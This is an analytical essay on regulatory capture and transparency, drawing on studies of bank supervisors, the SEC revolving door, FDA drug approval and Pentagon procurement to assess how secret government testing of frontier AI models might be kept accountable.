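Adding another regulator can also weaken supervision. Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both inspected a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient when the agencies started taking turns. They also cite the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from two federal regulators.

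### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

The revolving door is the most popular explanation for weak financial regulation. PBS reports that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated. She worries that officials are lenient because they want a job with these companies, and that the companies reward them with one.

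The rival "schooling" explanation is that companies hire former officials for their knowledge of the rules. If so, an ambitious official should want to become an expert and show it, which could mean being tougher. But this incentive can also cause harm, because officials who plan to sell their expertise gain from complicated rules.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a US bank regulator. When enforcement was strict, more regulators left for the private sector and more people joined the regulatory agencies. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left. The pattern fits the schooling explanation, since people who understand enforcement are more valuable when it is strict.

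However, this is weak evidence about individuals. Enforcement could be strict across a state while the people who got the best jobs were the few who had been lenient with their future employers. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent" and say it can't rule out such distortions.

The CVs also suggest that regulators struggle to keep good staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. People with more education left sooner. AI agencies may have this problem too, and a long ban on industry jobs could make hiring harder.

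In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster studied executives whom financial firms hired between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by about 0.6% more than its industry's. Investors might have expected the hire to bring favours, or they might have expected better management.

The firms' behaviour after the hire fits the second explanation better. In the following quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm borrowed less relative to its size. Neither change occurred when the new executive had no regulatory experience or came from an agency that didn't regulate the firm. Shive and Forster also found little sign of lighter enforcement in the two years before and after a hire. But they could count only public enforcement, so they conclude that any trading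 of favours was "not flagrant".

### The lawyers who left the SEC

The most detailed study of individual officials concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of them later left for private law firms. It measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

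On average, the lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher. A lawyer whose new firm was at the 75th percentile for SEC work had won 28% more in damages than one whose new firm was at the median. The first lawyer's cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

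The study found this pattern only among lawyers who left for firms that specialised in SEC cases. If the tougher lawyers were simply more able in general, those who left for other good firms should have been tougher too.

The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, does, however, report some evidence of favours when the SEC lawyers were based in Washington and when the defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers. Lawyers in Washington had better access to senior officials, and so more chance to build connections that a future employer might pay for.

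The bigger problem is that the SEC doesn't release data on the people and companies it investigated but never charged. A lawyer who wanted to do a future client a favour could have dropped the case before it became public. deHaan and colleagues tried to check for this using cases with heavy media coverage, which lawyers would have found harder to drop. They found no difference in toughness, but this is only an indirect test.

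Other studies point in both directions:

- Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang find that regulators who move between government and industry enforce rules more strictly than those who don't.
- Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 biggest diversified US banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire regulators with a lot of "bureaucratic capital", their term for what a regulator gains in office that is valuable to a bank. They argue that this gives the largest banks unequal influence.
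- Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on whether the revolving door has weakened the SEC's staff inconclusive.

Overall, the evidence favours schooling for work that the public can see, but it is much less reassuring about secret work. An SEC lawyer who wins a big case in court shows law firms how good they are, while an AI evaluator who writes a tough classified report gets no such publicity.

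But if the government won't publish its framework or threshold, companies could pay more for someone who knows them. Officials would then have a reason to keep the rules secret, even if none of them ever did a company a favour.

### Inside the New York Fed

Two unplanned disclosures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest US banks, show how supervisors can become deferential to banks when their work is confidential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim spent the summer of 2009 working with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents.

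Their confidential report found that supervisors were too deferential to their superiors and to the banks. Staff were afraid to speak up and wanted everyone to agree. CU Times (2014) quotes a supervisor from the report: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in."

The report didn't find corruption. In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), given to a Senate subcommittee, Beim said it had found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He described the problem as a "weak form" of capture, by which he meant that a regulator is too timid to enforce its rules strictly. (Carpenter and Moss use "weak capture" differently, for industry influence that leaves regulation still worth having.)

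Beim thought that supervisors' hope of a better-paid job and their need for information both made them timid. Around 1980, when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, his department was selling swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. The New York Fed asked to send a team to learn about them. He spent several hours explaining, but the officials still understood far less than the bankers who worked on swaps full time.

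A regulator can demand data, but Beim argued that data don't explain a company's strategy. To understand the strategy, the regulator needs people at the company to talk openly, and they are less likely to do so with someone who confronts them. This seems to apply strongly to AI, where a developer's staff may be the only people who know how to get the best performance out of a new model.

Dudley had asked for complete candour and got it. This supports the argument for secrecy, since supervisors might not have criticised their employer so bluntly in a public report. But the public saw the findings only because a commission investigating the financial crisis subpoenaed the report and put it online.

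The second disclosure came from Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed placed inside Goldman Sachs in November 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio before leaving in May 2012, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. The New York Fed's top official at Goldman called one of the bank's deals "legal but shady", a phrase that appears in the summary of This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. Beim told the Senate that this official had promised colleagues he would press Goldman hard, but was timid when the time came.

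Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a policy for handling conflicts of interest. Boing Boing (2014) repeats ProPublica's account of a 40-minute meeting in which her boss kept trying to persuade her to change this finding. She said she would submit it and then accept being overruled. The New York Fed fired her a week later, after seven months in the job.

It is hard to know how much of this was about Goldman. Some colleagues found Segarra abrasive, and the New York Fed strongly denied that it had failed to change its culture. ProPublica reports that a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was right. The Fed's official at Goldman left in 2013 for GE Capital, which Beim saw as a sign of the incentives at work, but GE Capital could also have hired him for his expertise.

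Even if Segarra was right about everything, one examiner's recordings can't prove that secrecy caused the timidity, but they do show how hard such timidity is for outsiders to discover. If her boss had persuaded her to change the finding, the file would have shown only that an examiner had no serious concerns.

### What carries over to AI

The 1989 law required regulators to publish their final orders, but it didn't open bank examinations to the public. Publishing the orders was apparently enough to change regulators' behaviour. An AI agency could similarly keep its tests and discussions private but publish any decision to restrict a model.

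The main harm from publication would be smaller in AI than in banking. News of a problem can bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived, because depositors have to withdraw their money before the bank runs out. An AI developer's customers don't need to leave before others do. They might cancel their subscriptions after a bad evaluation, and investors might sell their shares, but neither would make the model more dangerous.

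An agency can publish an order about a bank's low capital without creating a security risk, but it might have to leave the most important evidence out of an order about an AI model to avoid helping attackers. The public would then find it harder to judge whether the agency was right.

Outsiders would also have less public information to check an AI agency's decision against. Banks file regular financial reports, so a journalist could notice that a regulator had ignored a bank with very little capital. But AI developers choose much of what they publish about their models. If an AI agency came to rely on public information as bank regulators did, it might give too much weight to familiar benchmarks and too little to the unusual dangers that its own testers had found.

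The banking studies provide little evidence about whether publication would make AI developers less cooperative, because banks can't refuse an examination even if they dislike publicity. American AI developers are formally free to refuse an evaluation, though the June export controls suggest that refusing might harm them.

It would also take much longer to find out whether AI regulators were being lenient. Kleymenova and Tomy compared about 2,000 banks, and Agarwal and colleagues had 15 years of repeated ratings. By its own count, CAISI had completed only just over 40 evaluations as of May 2026, and the models often differed greatly from one another. Even with access to every classified file, researchers would struggle to separate favouritism from ordinary differences between models.

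## Does publishing the evidence discipline a regulator? Evidence from drug approval

Publishing trial results has corrected what doctors and patients believed about some drugs. It is much less clear that publication has made the regulator stricter, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually had the full results already. Studies of the FDA's decisions mostly examine other pressures, such as deadlines and advisers' financial ties.

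### Who sees the trial results

A drug company tests its own product. If it wants to use a trial to support an application, it must first register the trial with the FDA and specify how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. A company therefore can't easily hide a failed trial from the agency or choose a more flattering measure of success once it knows the results, although it can do both when it writes for a medical journal.

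The public sees only part of the evidence the FDA considers. The agency posts its scientific reviews of the drugs it approves, but for a long time it kept most of its rejection letters confidential.

With AI models, the US government runs its own tests, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's results. But Executive Order 14409 doesn't require developers to register their internal tests in advance, so a developer could run a hacking test five ways and report only the lowest score.

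### What 74 antidepressant trials showed

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how far journal accounts of drug trials differed from the FDA's. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial. They got the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had made FOIA requests, and the reviews of the other four from the FDA's website.

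| FDA's view of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked successful. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) successful. In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the measure the company had chosen in advance, and the article highlighted another result. Nine of the 11 left out the failed measure.

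The articles also made the drugs look more effective. Effect size here is the average difference between patients on the drug and those on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation (how much patients typically vary). It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher.

None of this shows that the FDA approved bad drugs. The drugs still beat the placebo in the full data, though by less than doctors thought. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them.

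Journal reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs (4 of 37 in the update, 3 of 36 in the original). They exaggerated the effect size by 0.05 for the newer drugs, compared with 0.10 for the older ones. The exaggeration disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

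Unsuccessful trials could still go unpublished. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, the FDA knew of seven trials, two of them successful, and only those two appeared in journals.

The improvement came after medical journals began to require companies to register trials publicly and a 2007 law made registration compulsory. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major role, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway. With only four new drugs, it is hard to separate these causes. Enforcement of the law has also been weak, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. But companies could no longer hide a failed trial without much fear that anyone would notice.

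### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which gives the reasons and often describes further data that might change the decision. These letters are probably the closest parallel to an AI evaluator's reasons for restricting a model. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) points out that the European Medicines Agency has to publish this kind of information. The FDA, however, historically left companies to explain why their drugs were rejected.

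Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and his colleagues compared 61 confidential FDA rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the drug companies' press releases. Most of the letters raised concerns about safety, effectiveness or both. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015), Lurie described the press releases as typically accurate but incomplete. An investor or patient who relied on them could therefore fail to learn why the FDA had rejected a drug.

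A later FDA study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), found a similar problem with the letters the agency sends when an application is too deficient to review. The study examined 103 letters, which gave 644 reasons for refusal. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of the letters and disclosed only 35 of the reasons (5%). Most of the 644 reasons were scientific, so the undisclosed ones were not just about missing paperwork.

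FDA staff wrote both studies, which was possible only because they had access to the confidential letters. They also had a stake in the result. Clinical Research News suggested that Lurie's study might be a prelude to a change in the agency's disclosure policy, and Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, criticised the study as part of an FDA campaign to release the letters.

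The main legal obstacle to publishing the letters was the protection of confidential commercial information. RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency* reported Lurie's view that the FDA would probably have to change its regulations to publish them, and added that Congress might have to change the law too. The White House has similarly claimed business confidentiality for its messages to AI developers about trusted partners.

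On July 10, 2025, the FDA published a first batch of more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024 and called this "radical transparency". All of the letters concerned drugs that the FDA had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, found that the vast majority were already on the FDA's website, so the release mainly made them easier to find.

The second batch, released in September, was more important because it contained 89 letters that the agency had never published, about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, call this a significant change in policy. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025) reports that the agency also promised to publish future letters as it sends them.

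If the FDA keeps that promise, outsiders can repeat Lurie's comparison, and companies will have less reason to leave things out of their press releases. The effect on the FDA is harder to predict. Its reviewers might take more care over letters that rival companies and patients will read, but they might also write more vaguely, as bank regulators did when their orders became public. Researchers would need to compare the letters from before and after 2025, and also how often the agency rejected drugs with similar evidence in each period.

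### Advisers with financial ties

The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote on a drug. Because the votes and many of the experts' financial interests are on record, researchers can check whether the two are connected.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the financial ties and votes of 1,379 committee members. The data covered 15 years and almost 16,000 votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly (2016), which published the study. Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in its favor. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias. This may be because they also had ties to the drug's competitors, or because no single company mattered much to them.

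It's less clear that the bias changed many outcomes. One biased member can't decide a lopsided vote, and the FDA doesn't have to follow its advisers. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that found little practical effect on committee decisions.

For AI, the result suggests asking whether an outside expert depends on one developer, not just whether the expert has ever taken money from the industry. Excluding everyone with any industry tie might lose many of the people who understand the models while removing little bias.

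Some of the patient and consumer representatives who speak for the public on FDA committees also have ties, because they work with advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientific advisers. The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to consult public interest groups, so it could have the same problem.

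### Reviewers who later work for the industry

Companies can also reward people after they advise or work for the regulator. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on approvals received payments from drug companies. It also cites a study by Bien and Prasad (2016), which found that 15 of 55 FDA staff who reviewed cancer and blood-disease drugs later worked or consulted for the industry.

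Fifteen out of 55 is a substantial share, but the count doesn't show whether those reviewers were lenient. The SEC lawyers who left for specialist defence firms, for instance, had been tougher than average. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, on UK drug regulation, argues more generally that neither a revolving door nor a conflict of interest proves that an official served the industry.

To test the suspicion, researchers would need to compare what the 15 did as reviewers with what the other 40 did. Drug approval at least produces decisions that people can compare. If a tester of frontier models later joins a developer, outsiders can see the job on the tester's online CV but can't look up what the tester concluded about that developer's models.

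### Approvals just before a deadline

Before 1992 the FDA had no binding deadline for reviewing a new drug, and patients and companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed a law, which it renews every five years, letting the agency charge companies fees, and in return the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. The standard deadline was 12 months, and later 10. Priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a disease that has no satisfactory therapy, get six months.

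Reviewers began to approve many drugs just before the deadline. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it hadn't already done so. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced, and it moved when the standard deadline changed from 12 months to 10, which is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals.

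Whether they also made approvals less safe is more controversial. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted missing four or five severe safety warnings, said the FDA had missed many too, and put his raw data online. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later got a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. These percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change the result noticeably.

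The 2012 study used 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a severe new warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli repeated the analysis with what they considered cleaner data and better controls, and found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a reason to defend the agency, though that doesn't make the reanalysis wrong.

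*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) offers evidence that doesn't depend on the American deadlines. Across the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, including Thanksgiving in the US and Lunar New Year in Asia. The drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths. These drugs didn't seem more complicated than others, and companies didn't seem to time their applications for a lenient December review.

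Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But they admit that regulators might be too cautious the rest of the time, in which case faster approvals could prevent more deaths than they cause.

Cohen and colleagues think hurried reviewers lean towards approving drugs because everyone can immediately count approvals, while side effects may take years to appear. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that missing a formal deadline is obvious and could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, but a poor decision may never be traced back to the rush. They also suspect that rushing does the most harm in the last stage of a review, when officials settle the safety warnings and plan how to manage the risks.

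The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 is much shorter but could create the same pressure, because a developer with a finished model will want to launch as soon as it ends. Thirty days may be enough for automated tests, but the UK institute's expert work could take several weeks. Mythos Preview's hacking scores were also still rising when the institute reached its limit on computation. A tester who ran out of time might report the last score as the model's true ability.

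Failing to finish a review on time also matters more for AI. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. The executive order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days but no power to delay its release, so an unfinished review could have the same effect as a favourable one unless officials used another power, such as export controls.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that when regulators approve drugs during a rush, they could review some of them again before making a final decision. An AI agency could similarly keep testing a model after the 30 days, while only the trusted partners have it. This would help only if someone could still delay the wider release.

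The industry wanted these deadlines, but that alone doesn't make them capture. Patients' groups also wanted faster decisions, and companies lose money when a drug they have launched turns out to be unsafe. The industry's share of the FDA's budget for drug reviews rose from 27% in 1993 to 75% in 2017, according to ProPublica figures in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. But a regulator could also rush its work for the sake of patients, or just to finish pending reviews before Christmas.

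### Aduhelm and the contacts nobody wrote down

In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it reduced amyloid plaques, which are deposits of protein in the brain. This reduction was a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that might predict a benefit to patients.

*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* explains why many people saw this as capture. FDA officials had told their advisory committee that they wouldn't rely on this measure, but then seem to have worked with Biogen's representatives on the plan to use it. A 2022 congressional report criticised the agency for undocumented contacts with Biogen.

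Close contact isn't always suspicious, since a regulator has to tell a company what evidence it wants. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* accepts that the case fits the story of capture but says capture doesn't fully explain how the FDA and the industry work together. The officials may have believed that patients with a terrible disease deserved a drug that might help.

Still, disclosure rules can't reveal contacts that nobody recorded. In this case, outsiders could see that something had changed because the committee had met in public and the approval then rested on different grounds, but requesting the file wouldn't have revealed the undocumented contacts. The same limit applies to FOIA requests about AI. The White House listed 28 messages to developers among the records it withheld, but such a list can't include a phone call or meeting that nobody wrote down.

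### How a fair regulator can favour large companies

Carpenter's "Protection without Capture" (2004) argues that a regulator can favour large, early firms without being captured. The FDA's priority rule shows how this could happen. The first good drug for a disease gets a six-month review, while a similar drug that arrives later may get ten months. The FDA reviews the first drug faster because patients have nothing else to take, but this also gives the company that makes it an advantage.

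Suppose, using invented numbers, that another month of review would prevent harm equivalent to 30 deaths. If patients have no other treatment, a month's delay would lead to 100 deaths, so the regulator should approve the drug now. If they already have a good treatment, the delay would lead to only 10, so the regulator should keep checking. A regulator that cared only about patients would therefore be stricter with a company whose drug had a good alternative than with one whose drug had none, even if the two drugs were equally safe.

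Experience could help large companies for a similar reason. A regulator that has seen a company run ten good trials can better judge how far to trust the eleventh. A new company has no record, so a careful regulator takes longer to review its drugs.

This is a reason to be careful with the evidence on AI. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for longer than with other developers, so its testers presumably know those companies' models better. If it reviewed their next models faster than a newcomer's, that alone wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

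The innocent explanation can justify a faster review for a company with a good record, but it doesn't explain why the White House showed its framework to leading developers and hid it from their smaller rivals, since keeping the rules from a new company doesn't make it safer. If large companies got quicker approvals because of favours, their products should cause more trouble afterwards than those of smaller companies that passed a stricter review. Researchers can look for this pattern in drugs because safety warnings are public, but there is no comparable record of the harm from each AI model.

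### Informing the public and changing the regulator

The antidepressant studies are good evidence that disclosure improves what the public knows. Without the FDA's files, doctors would still know of only 48 apparent successes and three failures. The benefit came from letting other people see what the agency had seen, and didn't require the FDA to change any of its decisions.

Publishing results seems less likely to change the decisions themselves. FDA reviewers already have the data, so publication can affect them only by letting other people judge their work. The advisory committees show that pressure from outside scrutiny can be weak. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* examined votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency usually agreed with its advisers. When they disagreed, the agency was more often the side that favoured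 approval. It approved some drugs after a negative vote, usually without asking the advisers again.

The FDA also consulted its committees less often over the period. A review of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets this as a strategy in which the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids going back to them before a controversial reversal. The agency may also have had practical reasons, such as the time it takes to organise a meeting when a deadline is approaching. But if the review is right, making one step public can lead a regulator to skip it.

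Publicity can even push a regulator towards leniency if it draws attention to the wrong thing. Cohen and colleagues note that the FDA emphasises how many drugs it has approved when it asks Congress for money. An AI agency that reported only how many models it had tested, or how quickly, might have a similar incentive to finish reviews early.

The drug studies have no equivalent of the 1989 banking law, though the FDA's rejection letters may eventually provide one. Until then, the evidence that publication makes a regulator act comes mainly from banking, where regulators had to publish their decisions and not just the data they received. If a government published developers' test scores but hid its own decisions, people could better judge the models but would still struggle to tell whether the regulator was doing its job.

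## Can cleared insiders replace public scrutiny? Evidence from defence procurement

People with security clearances can find problems in secret programmes that the public cannot see. But many of them work for the department that is buying the weapon, which can ignore them or cut their staff. In 2025 the Pentagon's independent test office lost about two-thirds of its civilian posts within a month.

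In one way, defence resembles secret AI testing more closely than banking or drug approval does, because the Defense Department itself buys weapons, tests them and decides what to classify. The department also has few suppliers. Several companies may compete to develop a major weapon, but usually only one makes it, so an official who finds a serious fault may have nobody else to buy from.

### When the tester is also a customer

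The NSA director decides which AI models count as covered, and the NSA also wants to use those models. President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 on June 5, 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum tells the security agencies to work with industry to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff. It also tells the NSA director and others to help companies secure their data centres.

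The agencies had already started buying. In May, MeriTalk mentioned recent Pentagon deals with major technology companies, and the NSA has reportedly been using versions of Mythos experimentally. But the public doesn't know how many officials use these models or how much their work would suffer without them, so it's hard to say how strong the conflict of interest is.

An agency that relies on a model has a reason to keep the model's developer happy. Suppose that NSA testers are about to declare a new model covered while their colleagues are waiting for its developer to adapt it for their own work. The testers can feel some pressure even if nobody offers them a job or a bribe.

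The pressure to be lenient with a supplier depends on how many good suppliers there are. In March the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their contract talks broke down, which it might not have done if Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model. That dispute also shows that a large customer can threaten a developer as well as defer to it. The government would find it harder to be strict with a developer that pulled far ahead of the others.

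### What happened when the Pentagon advertised its contracts

The best study of publicity in defence procurement, *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026), looks at small purchases. Since 2001, officials have had to use a government website to advertise most contracts they expect to exceed $25,000. The study used this cut-off as a natural experiment, since a $26,000 contract is much like a $24,000 one, except that officials are more likely to advertise it. It covered about 86,000 Defense Department contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000, from the 2015 to 2019 fiscal years.

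Officials may advertise smaller contracts too, and the rule has exceptions, so the advertised share rose only from about 30% to 50% at the cut-off. Contracts just above the cut-off received about 0.4 more bids than those just below. The rule changed the decision to advertise for only one contract in five, so this means roughly two extra bids for each contract that officials advertised because of the rule, compared with an average of 3.5 bids per contract in the study.

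| Outcome | Effect of advertising the contract |
|---|---|
| Number of bids | Up about 60% |
| Price when awarded | Down 6% |
| Chance of a cost overrun | Up 7.6 percentage points |
| Chance of a delay | Up 5.0 percentage points |

The last two figures come from a comparison limited to firms with enough contracts to study separately. Near the cut-off, only about one contract in ten ran over budget, so the increase is large.

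Advertising contracts seems to have increased overruns and delays by changing which firms won. When Carril and colleagues compared contracts held by the same firm, most of the increase in overruns and all of the increase in delays disappeared. Firms that learned of a contract from the website tended to bid low and then perform worse than those officials would have invited themselves.

The damage came mainly from the most complex quarter of purchases. For simple goods such as fuel and lumber, advertising reduced the price without clearly making anything worse. Carril and colleagues estimate that the department would save $104 million a year by advertising nearly all of its simplest purchases and far fewer of its complex ones.

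That would give officials more discretion over complex contracts, which they might not use well. Suspiciously many unadvertised contracts fell just below $25,000, which suggests that some officials adjusted their purchases to avoid the rule. This isn't necessarily corrupt, since advertising takes time. But the study also estimates that officials preferred suppliers they had used before, even after accounting for price and expected overruns.

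The closest parallel in AI is the choice of trusted partners. If the government published how to apply, more organisations would probably apply, including some that couldn't keep the model safe, so officials would still have to screen them. The study supports advertising straightforward roles more than it supports opening every role to anyone who asks.

The paper provides no direct evidence about secret programmes. It leaves out research contracts and major weapons, and officials don't have to advertise a contract if doing so would compromise national security.

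### Officials who join contractors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, matched Pentagon personnel records with tax records to count former defence officials working for contractors. Its report *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found that in 2019, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 people who had left senior or acquisition jobs at the Defense Department since 2014. Of these people, 1,616 came from acquisition, or purchasing. About 96% of the 1,718 worked for the nine of those contractors that make weapons.

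The contractors didn't know how many former officials they employed. Ten of them reported a total of 816 to GAO, while the government's records showed 1,149 at the same companies. No law requires companies to keep a list of these employees, and several said their personnel systems made it hard to produce one.

An earlier review, GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008), also estimated what the former officials worked on. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the review found 2,435 of them at 52 contractors in 2006. At least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine could have worked on the same contracts they had overseen in government. POGO, a group that campaigns against waste and corruption, quotes GAO's warning that the data were not designed to identify improper conduct.

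These counts show that many people move between the Pentagon and its contractors, but not that anyone did a company a favour. GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff over a decade. That could mean most people follow the rules, or that violations are hard to catch. In one case, a Pentagon product manager working on a large cloud-computing contract sought a job at Amazon and made false statements about it. The Pentagon's inspector general referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

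Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, asked how much investors valued these connections. They examined how appointments of Senate-confirmed Defense Department officials under six administrations affected the share prices of companies where the appointees had recently worked.

The working-paper version, Luechinger and Moser (2012), covers 85 such announcements. On the day of the news, the company's shares rose on average by 0.82% more than overall market movements would predict, or about $164 million for a company worth $20 billion. The effect was larger for top posts and for appointments that investors hadn't expected, and randomly chosen "placebo" events showed no effect. Shares also rose when companies hired former officials, but that evidence was statistically weaker.

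The result for appointments is harder to explain innocently than similar results in finance, where share prices rose when a firm hired a former regulator. The new hire might improve the firm's management. With appointments, a firm's former executive or director goes to work for the government, and investors still value the firm more highly.

Still, share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors might be wrong. They might also expect a legal benefit, such as a department that understands the firm's products better. Luechinger and Moser also cite a study that found that news about Vice President Dick Cheney and his health had no significant effect on companies connected to him.

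At least one such favour has been proven. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force acquisition official, agreed to an inflated price for Boeing's tanker aircraft and gave the company confidential information about a competitor in return for a well-paid job there. The case confirms that such favours happen, which the share-price study can only suggest, but one case can't show how common they are.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

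Congress has tried to keep weapons testing independent of the people who buy the weapons. In 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests, Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether a weapon works under realistic combat conditions.

The office has strong legal protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must explain any dismissal to Congress. The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons, and the director can take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval.

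The table compares the office with the AI testing arrangements in Executive Order 14409.

| Safeguard | Pentagon test office | AI testing under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the buyer | Independent of all acquisition officials | NSA director decides coverage; NSA also uses the models |
| Access to evidence | Any Defense Department records the director considers necessary | Whatever developers volunteer, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
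| Reports to Congress | Every year, and whenever Congress asks | None required |
| Public version | Law requires an unclassified version without restrictions on sharing | None required |

Congress legislated twice to secure the last safeguard. In 1994 it required an unclassified version of the annual report whenever the director sent a classified one. But a department can still limit who sees an unclassified document by labelling it "controlled unclassified information". In December 2021 Breaking Defense reported that the test office planned to restrict information about weapons programmes. A year later, Congress amended the law so that the director must also send it a version without those controls.

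On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO (2026). The Defense Department said this was to strengthen "operational security". The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reports in *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026) that readers now need a special access card, and that the department feared adversaries would use AI to exploit the data.

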